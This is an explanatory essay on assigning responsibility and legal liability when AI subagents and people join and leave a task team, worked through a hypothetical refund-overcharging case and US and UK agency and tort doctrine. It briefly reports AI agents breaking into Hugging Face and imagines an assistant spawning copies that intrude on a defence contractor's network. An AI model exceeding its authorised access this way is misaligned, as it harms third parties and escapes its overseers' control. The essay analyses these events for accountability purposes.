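# Tracing responsibility in teams whose human and AI members keep changing

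## What changes when people and AI agents are assembled for a single task?

A changing team is a group of people and AI agents that an organisation assembles for one task, and whose membership changes during the task or ends with it. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. In law, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. Calling software an "AI agent" does not by itself make it a legal agent. The people in the team may be employees or contractors, and the AI agents may run on the systems of more than one firm. If the work harms someone, an investigator or a court has to establish who did what, possibly after the team has dispersed.

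Short-lived teams predate AI. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) used a distinction from psychology to help sort the teams in 53 research papers. Long-term teams, such as management teams, last for an extended period, while ad hoc teams, such as emergency response crews, form for a specific event and then disband. Hughes and Habli add that people can join or leave a team without ending it. AI agents mostly make teams easier to assemble, because nobody has to recruit the agents and one instruction can start several.

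*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey published by the consultancy McKinsey in August 2026, reports that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year before. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. The survey shows that AI agents are common in large firms, but not how firms combine them with people in teams. In interviews at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it.

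Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their AI agents produced, so a firm in that position cannot assume that a person has read the work. Anthropic is not a typical employer, and its figures are probably a better guide to where other firms are heading than to where they are now.

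### How members join, change and disappear

Anthropic's research tool uses what the company calls an orchestrator-worker pattern. One AI agent, the orchestrator, divides a task and starts other AI agents, its subagents, to do the parts in parallel. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, describes the mechanics in enough detail to follow step by step, though other products may differ.

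The orchestrator chooses a type of subagent by matching the job to a short written description of each available type, then writes a message summarising the job. The subagent starts from that message, its own standing instructions and, usually, the project's instruction files. It does not receive the conversation that led to the job, so if the orchestrator leaves a condition out of the message, the subagent may never learn of it. When the subagent finishes, it returns a report, and its intermediate steps stay in a separate file. By default, subagents can start other subagents up to three layers below the main conversation, and twenty can run at once. There is no cap on the total over a session. In an ordinary terminal session, the user receives only the top layer's summary.

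Each time someone starts an AI model, they create a new instance, a running copy with its own instructions and history. Dozens of instances of the same model may work on one project under different instructions, so blaming "the model" does not identify which instance acted.

Instances are also less stable than people. An orchestrator can fork, starting a subagent that inherits its entire conversation so far, its model and its tools. If a subagent's model becomes unavailable and the user has set up a fallback, Claude Code switches the subagent to another model and the work continues. A finished subagent can resume later with the same identifier and its history intact. If someone edits the file that defines a type of subagent while the project is running, the next subagent of that type to start will follow the new version.

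The trace remains after the task ends. It is the time-ordered record of what an AI agent received, produced and did. Claude Code keeps a transcript for each subagent and deletes it after 30 days unless the user changes the setting.

### The refund case

In a hypothetical case, a product manager at an insurer orders a change to the software that calculates customers' refunds. An orchestrator takes the job and starts six subagents. The insurer runs four, and a contracting firm runs the other two on a different model. One subagent writes a wrong rule into the program. Another writes the automated test that should catch the error but repeats the mistake, so the program passes. A contract engineer reviews the resulting 1,400 lines of code in 12 minutes. A staff engineer then gives the sign-off, a recorded approval by a named person that lets work proceed, and the change goes live.

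Ninety days later, the insurer finds that it has overcharged 3,000 customers by $40 each, or $120,000 in all. The product manager has moved to another post, and the contract engineer has left. The orchestrator now runs on an updated model. The six subagents no longer exist, and the contractor firm, which keeps logs for 30 days, erased the relevant ones about two months before the insurer found the error. Of the ten members, counting the manager, only the staff engineer, who wrote none of the code, is still in place.

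Who is "responsible" here depends on whether the word means responsibility, accountability or liability, which can fall on different members. For tracing causes, responsibility means having contributed to an outcome in a way that can merit blame or credit. Accountability means having to explain the outcome to someone who can impose consequences. Liability means having to pay or be punished for it under the law. The staff engineer may have to explain the sign-off to a superior without owing a customer money, and a company can owe money for something that none of its managers did. The subagent that wrote the rule made the most direct contribution, but it has no money, no longer exists, and on most views could not merit blame.

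The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers frequently conflate responsibility with liability, and that a fixation on who must compensate whom hides other useful questions. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum emphasized answerability instead. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose analysis the encyclopedia uses as a framework, distinguished four senses of responsibility: role, cause, liability and capacity. Role-responsibility, which covers the duties that come with a position, is the sense most exposed to changes of membership because the person holding the position can change.

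### Two older problems

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands, and it is now a standard problem in the ethics of computing. The usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) also uses, is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors played a part, but so did poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. The investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

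Thompson (2017) does not think this should end the search for responsible individuals. In *Designing Responsibility*, he argues that if an inquiry blames only the organisation, all its members come out equally guilty or equally excused, whatever each of them did. He proposes asking whether each person's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether the person acted without the excuse of ignorance or compulsion.

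In the refund case, nearly everyone involved counts as a cause of the overcharging. A correct rule would have prevented it. A correct test should have exposed the wrong rule, a slower review might have, and a refusal from the staff engineer would have stopped the release. Thompson expects this. He says that being one cause among many does not make someone the most important cause, and that to single anyone out we also have to judge what that person was supposed to do. He also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway, because if it excuses one person, it excuses all the others too.

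Thompson holds that an executive can be responsible for a particular mistake without having foreseen it, if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. He concedes that after an inquiry has blamed everyone as far as it fairly can, the harm may still exceed the sum of the individual faults.

The other problem concerns machines that learn. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the ordinary practice of blaming the operator when a machine works as specified and the manufacturer when it does not. Both judgments rest on control, which for Matthias requires knowledge of the relevant facts and a free choice among alternatives. In his example, a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that the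 lift had changed its own parameters since delivery, so nobody at the factory could have predicted what it would do that day. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to take responsibility for what it does. In his view, society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

This fits AI agents only partly, because Matthias's machines rewrite their own rules in use, whereas the model beneath an AI agent normally stays fixed during a task. A closer parallel is the memory that Claude Code can give a subagent, a folder of notes that the subagent writes and consults in later conversations. But those notes are text that a person can open, while Matthias was worried about neural networks, whose stored information nobody could inspect directly.

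Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, object that whatever looks like a decision by the machine goes back to permissions someone set, training someone designed and a deployment someone authorised. They argue that calling the system "autonomous" after a failure draws attention away from those choices. But they do not think this makes fault easy to find, because the usual methods assume human actors, sequential decisions and legible causes, and AI agents break all of these assumptions at once.

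In the refund case the responsibility gap looks narrow. Nobody at the insurer could have predicted this particular wrong rule, but anyone who commissions software from AI agents should expect some wrong rules, so by Thompson's standard unpredictability is no excuse. Matthias considers having a human expert check each output and take responsibility for it, but sets the idea aside for his own example, a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, because the machine is meant for places that have no expert. The insurer did have experts, its two engineers, so its situation is much closer to the problem of many hands.

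### What changing membership adds

Thompson and Matthias both start with a known set of participants. Thompson asks how much blame each official deserves, and Matthias asks whether the operator or the manufacturer deserves any. Thompson comes closest to the problem of changing membership when he remarks that some of the people who designed a failed organisation "are no longer around." He proposes appointing named overseers who must monitor the organisation's structure and will be to blame next time if they neglect it. That is sensible, but it does little to help explain a failure that has already happened.

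When a team's membership changes, it may be unclear who was on it. Claude Code has an experimental feature, off by default, that lets AI agents work as teammates and message one another directly. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that the program keeps a file listing the members, updates it as they join, go idle or leave, and deletes it when the session ends. With the feature on, a team can form without the user asking for one, because any subagent that the orchestrator names may start as a teammate. A later agent can reuse an earlier one's name. For the first month, an investigator might rebuild the list from the stored transcripts. Under the default settings, the transcripts are gone after 90 days.

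Membership can also be unclear while the work is going on. Qadri and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied a single AI agent that a large technology company had placed in several teams at once, and found people still negotiating its boundaries. Groups of agents can also be much larger than six subagents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 AI agents in contact with one another in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

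An investigator with a complete list of members still has to know who held which duty at the relevant moment. The ideal evidence is a delegation chain, the recorded sequence from the person who authorised the task to the member that acted. Every handover, the transfer of a task and its attached duties from one member to another, adds a link. In Claude Code's teams, some handovers involve no person, because a teammate that finishes one task can claim the next available one itself. Plans can also be approved without review. When a teammate has to plan before it acts, it sends its plan to the lead, but the program approves the plan on arrival, without the lead reviewing it. An investigator who found only the approval could easily assume that somebody had judged the plan.

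*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) uses the term "authority confusion" for when people and AI agents work without clear boundaries of decision-making power. It also observes that one AI agent's output often becomes another's input, so errors spread and become hard to attribute. The insurer's wrong test may have arisen this way, if the subagent that wrote it worked from the faulty rule. Or both subagents may have followed the same faulty message from the orchestrator, which would shift much of the fault to the orchestrator. The code would be identical in either case, so the insurer needs the messages and the order in which they arrived to determine which happened.

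The insurer may also have nobody to ask. The contract engineer has left but can still be found, and may remember why the review took 12 minutes. If a subagent has been deleted, only the records someone stored remain. The orchestrator has the same name and job but now runs on an updated model. The insurer can give it the original request again and watch how it divides the work. But without the old model and instructions, this would test only the new orchestrator, and a correct result would not show that the old one had worked correctly.

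## Who is legally answerable for what a temporary team does?

The insurer owes the 3,000 customers their money back, assuming that its contracts with them specify how it calculates refunds. A company that charges more than a contract allows has broken it, even if nobody was careless, so the customers do not need to know which team member made the mistake. Few people would go to court over $40, but a regulator might act for them, or one customer might bring a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position.

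Finding the right defendant gets harder when the insurer tries to recover some of the $120,000 from the contracting firm, or when a team's work harms a stranger who has no contract with anyone involved. A stranger has to rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, and usually has to link someone's fault to a person or company that can pay. American courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence that caused only financial loss, so the customers would probably fail if they sued the staff engineer personally. The refund case is still a fair test of the tort rules, since the same team could have written software for a boiler, where a mistake could injure someone.

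### How one person's act becomes another's

Courts in the United States usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It does not bind courts, but they often adopt its rules. Under the institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agency relationship exists only if the principal shows assent to it and the legal agent consents. Employees are legal agents of their employer. A company can also be a legal agent, so the contracting firm may have been one for the insurer.

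A legal agent has actual authority for an act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants it done. The staff engineer had actual authority to release the change if the insurer had given an engineer in that post reason to believe it wanted the change released. Later changes in the team do not affect this authority, because it depends only on what the agent reasonably believed at the time of the act.

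Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of something the principal did, that someone has authority to act for the principal. That person's act binds the principal even if the principal had privately forbidden it. Apparent authority does not end just because actual authority does, which is a problem for a team whose members come and go. Suppose the contract engineer, after leaving, still had an email address at the insurer and used it to order more work from the contracting firm. The firm could probably hold the insurer to the order if it had no reason to know that the engineer had left.

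A principal can ratify an act that someone carried out in its name without authority, either in words or by knowingly keeping the benefit. The law then treats the act as authorised from the start. The principal normally has to know the important facts, so the insurer could not have ratified the overcharging during the 90 days when it knew nothing about it, though it might do so by keeping the money after finding out. A principal who knows that it lacks the facts and ratifies anyway takes the risk of what they turn out to be. For example, a manager who adopts a contractor's unauthorised work, knowing that they haven't read it, takes the risk of what it contains.

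Subagents in the Restatement are persons, not AI systems. An agent may appoint a subagent if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. The subagent then acts for both the agent and the principal, and the agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If the contracting firm had hired a freelancer for the refund job, it would have had to answer to the insurer for the freelancer's mistakes. An orchestrator and its AI subagents look much the same on a diagram, but the orchestrator owns nothing and cannot be sued, so it cannot bear that responsibility. A claimant has to look for the firm that was running the software.

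For torts, the most important rule is vicarious liability, which makes one person pay for another's wrong even without being at fault. An employer is liable for torts that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, which covers assigned work and other conduct subject to the employer's control. An act falls outside the scope if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Careless work is still within the scope, so the insurer would be liable for a careless sign-off by its staff engineer. The engineer would also be personally liable, but claimants usually pursue the employer because it has more money.

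The contract engineer is a harder case. For this rule, the American Law Institute treats a legal agent as an employee if the principal has the power to direct how the agent does the job, whether or not it uses that power. If the insurer dictated how to review code, the contract engineer could count as its employee, regardless of how the arrangement was described on paper. If the engineer was free to choose the method, the insurer would not normally be vicariously liable for the 12-minute review, but it could still be liable for its own carelessness in relying on it.

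### Software as a tool, or as if it were an employee

None of these rules applies directly to an AI agent, because they all concern persons, which in law means individuals or organisations that can hold rights and owe duties. Software cannot consent to an agency relationship or owe anyone loyalty, so the American Law Institute's official commentary treats a computer program as an instrumentality, or tool, of whoever uses it. On this view, a malfunction has the same legal consequences as that of any other tool, even if nobody anticipated it. The commentary dates from 2006, when programs could do far less, but software still lacks legal capacity, however intelligent it becomes.

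If an AI agent is treated as a tool, the company using it loses some defenses, such as the claim that the agent exceeded its authority. An insurer could not disown a refund because the orchestrator had gone beyond its instructions, just as it could not make that argument about a calculator.

In negligence, though, the tool approach can leave a victim worse off. Imagine that both engineers had reviewed the rule carefully for two days and still missed the error. If a human employee had written the rule carelessly, the employer would be vicariously liable. If an AI agent wrote it and the court treats the agent as a tool, the claimant has to find a person who was careless in choosing, instructing, testing or supervising the agent, or show that the product was defective. There may be no such person, so a firm could reduce its liability by replacing employees with AI agents.

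A court could close this gap by analogy, asking whether a competent programmer would have written the rule and, if not, holding the firm answerable as it would for an employee. The analogy is incomplete, however. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer science and law share the problem of instructions that leave too much unsaid, but that computer science has neglected loyalty and the position of third parties, two central parts of agency law. Loyalty would matter if the contracting firm had set up its two subagents to save its own computing costs in ways that weakened the insurer's tests. A human legal agent who secretly made that trade would breach a duty, but when software makes it, the breach has to be the contracting firm's.

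In the refund case as it happened, the tool approach is probably enough. The contract engineer went through 1,400 lines in 12 minutes, almost two lines a second, and the staff engineer approved the result. A claimant could easily argue that a person had been careless.

### Workers lent from one firm to another

Courts have long dealt with workers who are on one firm's payroll but doing another firm's job. The borrowed servant rule moves vicarious liability from the lender to the borrower if the borrower has taken over control of the worker. In *Standard Oil v. Anderson* (1909), the US Supreme Court held that a winch operator remained Standard Oil's servant although a loading firm gave the signals. The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1947). A harbour board had hired out a crane with its driver, under a contract that made the driver the hirer's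 servant. The Lords still held the board liable, because the hirer could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane.

Suppose a court extended this legal rule to the contracting firm's two subagents. The contracting firm would remain liable, because it chose the model they ran on and presumably wrote their standing instructions. The insurer's orchestrator gave them their tasks, but that is close to telling a crane driver what to lift. If the orchestrator's message contained the wrong rule, however, the insurer in effect controlled how they worked and would be liable instead. This question doesn't arise for the four subagents that the insurer ran itself, because they weren't lent by another firm. The legal rule is also little use to a claimant who cannot show whose subagent made the mistake, a problem for which courts have developed other rules.

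In *McConnell v. Williams* (1949), a hospital intern put too much silver nitrate into a newborn's eyes, blinding the child in one eye. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania allowed a jury to hold the obstetrician liable, even though the hospital employed the intern. The court compared a surgeon in the operating room to the captain of a ship. This "captain of the ship" doctrine is attractive for temporary teams because a patient under anaesthetic cannot tell who was working for whom, and the doctrine gives the patient one person to sue.

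The doctrine fits the refund case poorly. A surgeon is in the room and can stop an assistant, whereas the staff engineer signed off only after the others had finished. The orchestrator directed the subagents as they worked, but it cannot pay. Surgeons also carry insurance against such claims, and most staff engineers do not. Some courts no longer apply the doctrine even to surgeons. In *Sparger v. Worley Hospital* (1977), the Texas Supreme Court rejected it and went back to asking whether the surgeon had the right to control the nurses in the particular task.

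Under both doctrines, courts tend to look for a single employer. According to the trade magazine Building, lawyers had assumed since the early 19th century that only one party could control a worker at a time, and so only one could be vicariously liable. The English Court of Appeal abandoned that assumption in 2005, in *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd and others*. The chain of firms resembled that of a modern software project. According to Pinsent Masons' *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer*, a factory owner hired one company to install air conditioning, that company subcontracted work to a second, and the second took fitters and their mates from a third. One of the mates crawled through a duct and broke the sprinkler system, which flooded the factory.

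A fitter from the second company and a fitter from the third had both been supervising the mate. The court held both companies vicariously liable because each could and should have stopped him. Thompsons' *Dual vicarious liability for same act shared by employer and non-employer* reports that each had to contribute 50 percent. Lord Justice May relied on control, but Lord Justice Rix doubted that control should decide everything and asked whether the worker was so much a part of both businesses that it was just to hold both liable.

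The choice of test matters for a temporary team. Under May's test, the insurer and the contracting firm might both be liable for a mistake by one of the firm's subagents if each could have stopped it, and an equal split would cost them $60,000 each. Under Rix's test, the case for shared liability looks weaker, because a subagent that exists for one job barely becomes part of anyone's business. Courts also do not automatically hold both parties liable. Law Gazette's *Bounced into liability* describes a 2006 case in which a man badly injured by a nightclub bouncer sued both the club and the security firm that had supplied the bouncer. The Court of Appeal held only the club liable, because it had taken over control of the bouncer's work.

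All of these doctrines start from a tort committed by a human worker, so a court could apply them to an AI agent only by analogy. They may not matter much between the insurer and the contracting firm, because two firms can agree in advance who will bear the cost of mistakes. A well-drafted contract would probably settle how to divide the $120,000 before a judge had to apply any of these doctrines. But as the harbour board found, such a contract does not determine whom an injured outsider may sue.

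### What courts and legislatures have done about AI

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for a chatbot went against Air Canada. Jake Moffatt booked flights after his grandmother died, and the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website (Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

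That is the tool approach, and it worked without anyone identifying a careless employee. The tribunal found that the airline itself had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. If other courts are as willing to find a company careless when its software makes a mistake, it will make little difference whether an AI agent is treated as a tool or as an employee. But the tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

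*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the software's supplier can be held liable. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through the hiring platform of Workday, a software company, and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Mobley alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main federal claims proceed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley alleges that Workday's customers had delegated to it a traditional function of employers, rejecting applicants.

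Lin saw no basis for treating an automated delegate differently from a human one, because doing so would let employers escape the statutes by buying software. Under the order, however, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's vendor is not the employer's legal agent, since the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The order also does not make software a legal agent, because the possible agent in this case is Workday, a company. Lin took Mobley's allegations as true, as a court must at that stage.

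The case is still some way from trial. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that Lin gave preliminary approval in May 2025 for other applicants to join the age claim. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* explains that in June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law go ahead, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the screening tools there. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Workday failed in July to get permission to appeal immediately on the age claim.

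On November 10, Workday asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined that claim, and to refuse the applicants' request for a class action. The hearing is on March 9, 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday mainly argues that recruiters at each employer made the decisions and that each customer configured the software for itself, so the court could judge agency only job by job. If Lin accepts that last point, claimants in such cases may have to prove each delegation separately, which would be expensive for people with small individual losses.

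Under Lin's reasoning, the outcome of the refund case would depend on what work the insurer had handed over. AI agents that decided each customer's refund would resemble Workday's tools. The contracting firm's subagents only helped to write a program, under the insurer's orchestrator, so they are more like the spreadsheet. Lin's reasoning rests on the wording of discrimination statutes, so a court might not extend it to overcharging at all.

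Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The statute, published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), still allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or entity. According to the staff analysis in the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments AB 316* (2025), nobody had yet tested the autonomy defence in court, so the bill was "largely preemptive."

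In the analysis's example, a company skips safety tests on its navigation software, and a car using the software speeds up at a road closure and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian still has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, broke it by skipping the tests, and thereby caused the injury. The company can still argue that the carmaker shares the blame for leaving out a manual override. It loses only the argument that the software's decision to accelerate was an independent cause.

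TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the bill would risk imposing strict liability (liability without fault) and would shut out arguments about foreseeability. The final text addresses most of that objection, but perhaps concedes too much. A Californian insurer could not argue that its AI agents had acted on their own, but it could make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen this particular wrong rule.

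Srinivasan argues on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that AB 316 assumes a single AI system with an identifiable developer. When one company's AI agent picks another company's at runtime, no human has chosen the combination, and she thinks the statute leaves unclear which company loses the defence. That seems wrong, because the text denies the defence to every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI. Her stronger point is that a court cannot apportion fault between firms without a record of what passed between their AI agents. As one option, she suggests presuming that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility. In the refund case, that could place primary responsibility on a software company that had never heard of the refund job, ahead of the insurer that ordered it.

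*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would also make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is debatable whether a wrong refund rule is an "action against" a customer. If it is, the customers could pursue the model's developer, which none of the agency rules lets them do easily.

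On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, using a legal approach that avoids agency law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for a danger to the public at large, and accuses it of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. The state wants a court to change OpenAI's practices and take away profits from them. It also alleges unfair competition and seeks civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) adds an accusation that the company stonewalled state investigations. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every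 major AI lab has identified.

The court has yet to rule on these allegations, but the theory would apply well to a dispersed team. Because Bonta accuses the company of its own misconduct, the state may not have to prove which AI agent did what. A regulator could likewise challenge the insurer's practice of releasing 1,400 lines of code after a 12-minute review, and could do so without asking who wrote the wrong rule.

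### Is it enough to hold people and firms liable?

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, think the law should judge the people and firms who design, deploy and use AI. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they note that many legal rules depend on what someone intended. Current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so a firm might avoid those rules by letting a program act for it. In *Mobley*, for example, Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate.

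Ayres and Balkin propose to remedy this with objective standards. A court can ask whether conduct met a standard of reasonable care, presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of an act, or impose strict liability. The people and organisations behind the AI would have to meet the standard, and a firm could not lower its duty of care by replacing a person with an AI agent. This would cover the case of the careful insurer whose AI agent writes a bad rule, at least if courts held the agent's work to the standard expected of a competent programmer.

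In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) agree that the law must connect each AI agent's acts to a human, but they do not think this will be enough. In their opening story, set in 2030, a user taps "Yes" when an AI assistant offers to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults AI agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and the user was at best vaguely aware of what they did.

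Arbel and colleagues' best argument against Ayres and Balkin is that a standard of care requires only the precautions a reasonable person could have taken, and the user in the story may have done nothing unreasonable. Strict liability would make someone pay, but it prevents harm only to the extent that person can control the AI agent. Arbel and colleagues expect this control to weaken as AI agents run for longer with less supervision. They want the law to penalise AI agents directly, so that a competent agent, conscious or not, would avoid harmful acts because the penalty would set back its own goals.

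Ayres and Balkin's side can reasonably reply that a firm liable for all the harm its AI agents cause has a reason to decide more carefully how many to use, what permissions to give them and whose models to buy, even if it cannot control each act. Penalising an AI agent works only if the agent still exists and has something to lose. The refund subagents had no assets and were gone before anyone noticed the error. Arbel and colleagues recognise this difficulty and propose companies that would have their own assets and human owners but be run by AI agents.

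Strict liability has its own weakness, because a small contracting firm may go bankrupt before it has paid. Compulsory insurance would help, as it does for drivers. The insurer in the refund case can afford $120,000, and people at the firm made the decisions that let the error through, so Ayres and Balkin's approach handles that case adequately. The argument for direct penalties is strongest when a capable AI agent knowingly gets around the controls of a firm that took every reasonable precaution. Even then the firm could be made to pay, but penalizing the agent would add deterrence if AI agents turn out to respond to fines as companies do.

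## What happens when no one can show which member caused the harm?

A claimant who sues for negligence must normally prove that a particular defendant was careless and that this carelessness caused the harm. The usual standard of proof is "more likely than not", or a probability above 50 percent. If one of two people certainly caused an injury, and each is equally likely to have done so, the probability for each is exactly 50 percent and the claimant loses against both.

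Courts are reluctant to hold anyone liable on probability alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a driver into a parked car at night, and only one company had a licence to run buses on that street. The highest court in Massachusetts still ruled against the driver, because the bus might have belonged to someone else. Here, the insurer ran four of the six subagents, so if each was equally likely to have written the wrong rule, there is a two in three chance that one of the insurer's did. That probably wouldn't be enough to hold the insurer liable.

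The customers avoid this problem by claiming under their contracts, but the insurer faces it if it wants the contracting firm to bear some of the loss. So does an injured person who has no contract to rely on. Suppose the same team had written a control program for a boiler maker instead, and a wrong rule in the program made a boiler explode and injure a visitor.

### When the whole team has to explain

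In 1939 Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed and woke with a sharp pain near his right shoulder. He later developed paralysis there and could not lift the arm. Because he had been unconscious, he could not say who had hurt him or how, so he sued the doctors, the nurses and the hospital's owner. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the California Supreme Court revived it in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944).

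The court applied *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from the accident. The accident must be of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence, its cause must have been under the defendant's exclusive control, and the injured person must not have contributed to it. Ybarra could not meet the control condition as courts had usually applied it. The defendants objected that he was trying to hold them liable "en masse", although some of them were not legally responsible for the others. The court replied that everyone who had controlled his body, or the instruments that might have injured him, bore "the burden of initial explanation."

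Ybarra's carers were a mixed team, rather like the one in the refund case. The surgeons were independent contractors, while the anaesthetist and one of the nurses worked for the hospital's owner. The court held that neither the number of defendants nor their relationships decided the matter, and that a defendant who had control at one time or another had to explain the injury. This included any member whose part had ended before the patient woke.

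The court's main reason was that the defendants had the evidence and the patient did not. Open Casebook's *Res Ipsa Loquitur* notes that the doctrine developed before modern discovery, which lets each side make the other hand over documents. Discovery solves much of the problem where documents exist. If a firm has deleted both the subagents and their logs, the claimant is in a position close to Ybarra's.

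The court confined its decision to patients who suffer unusual injuries while unconscious during medical treatment. The California Supreme Court later extended it only slightly, to a patient hurt by an explosion during the removal of a wart. Courts have been more cautious about applying it outside hospitals. In *Samson v. Riesing* (1974), mothers of school band members cooked turkeys separately for a luncheon, and a guest got salmonella poisoning from the salad they made with the meat. Wisconsin's Supreme Court refused to hold the cooks liable as a group when nobody could show whose turkey had carried the bacteria.

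The visitor hurt by the boiler is as helpless as a patient, but the program is more like the salad because different members made the parts and someone mixed them, so a court could rule either way. The insurer would have a much weaker claim against the contracting firm because, unlike an unconscious patient, the insurer directed the work through its own orchestrator and could have asked for longer log retention before the job began.

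### Two hunters and one shot

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail with Charles Summers both fired at a bird in his direction from 75 yards away. One pellet hit his eye and another his lip. The trial court found both men negligent but could not tell whose gun had fired the pellet that hit the eye. The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof, so each man had to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole damage.

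Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the full sum from any one of the wrongdoers, who can then try to recover a share from the others. If the contracting firm went bankrupt, the boiler maker would have to pay the visitor everything. Many American states have limited the rule because it can make a slightly careless defendant pay for a very careless one. Since 1986, defendants in California have owed only their own share of damages for losses such as pain and suffering, though they can still owe all of the medical bills and lost earnings.

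*Summers* is easier to defend than *Ybarra* because both hunters had been careless and only the cause was in doubt, whereas Ybarra had not shown that any particular defendant did anything wrong. But *Summers* is also harder to use, because the claimant must show that every defendant was careless and, according to FindLaw's *Summers v. Tice Case Summary*, that no third person could have caused the injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the court refused to extend the rule to a claimant who had sued only a few of the roughly 200 companies that had made a harmful drug. It instead let her recover from each company she had sued according to its share of the market.

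The visitor would not need *Summers* against the boiler maker, because the hurried review is good evidence of carelessness and a slower one might have caught the rule, whoever wrote it. A claim against the contracting firm would need evidence that the firm itself had been careless in setting up or checking its two subagents, since merely running them is not negligence.

### Adding up what a team knew

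Some claims, and many crimes, depend on what the defendant knew. Under a doctrine called imputation, the law generally treats a principal as knowing whatever its legal agent knows, if the fact matters to the agent's duties and the agent is not secretly working against the principal. If the contract engineer was the insurer's legal agent, noticed the wrong rule and kept quiet, the law would probably treat the insurer as having known about the overcharging all along. That could turn an honest breach of contract into something closer to fraud.

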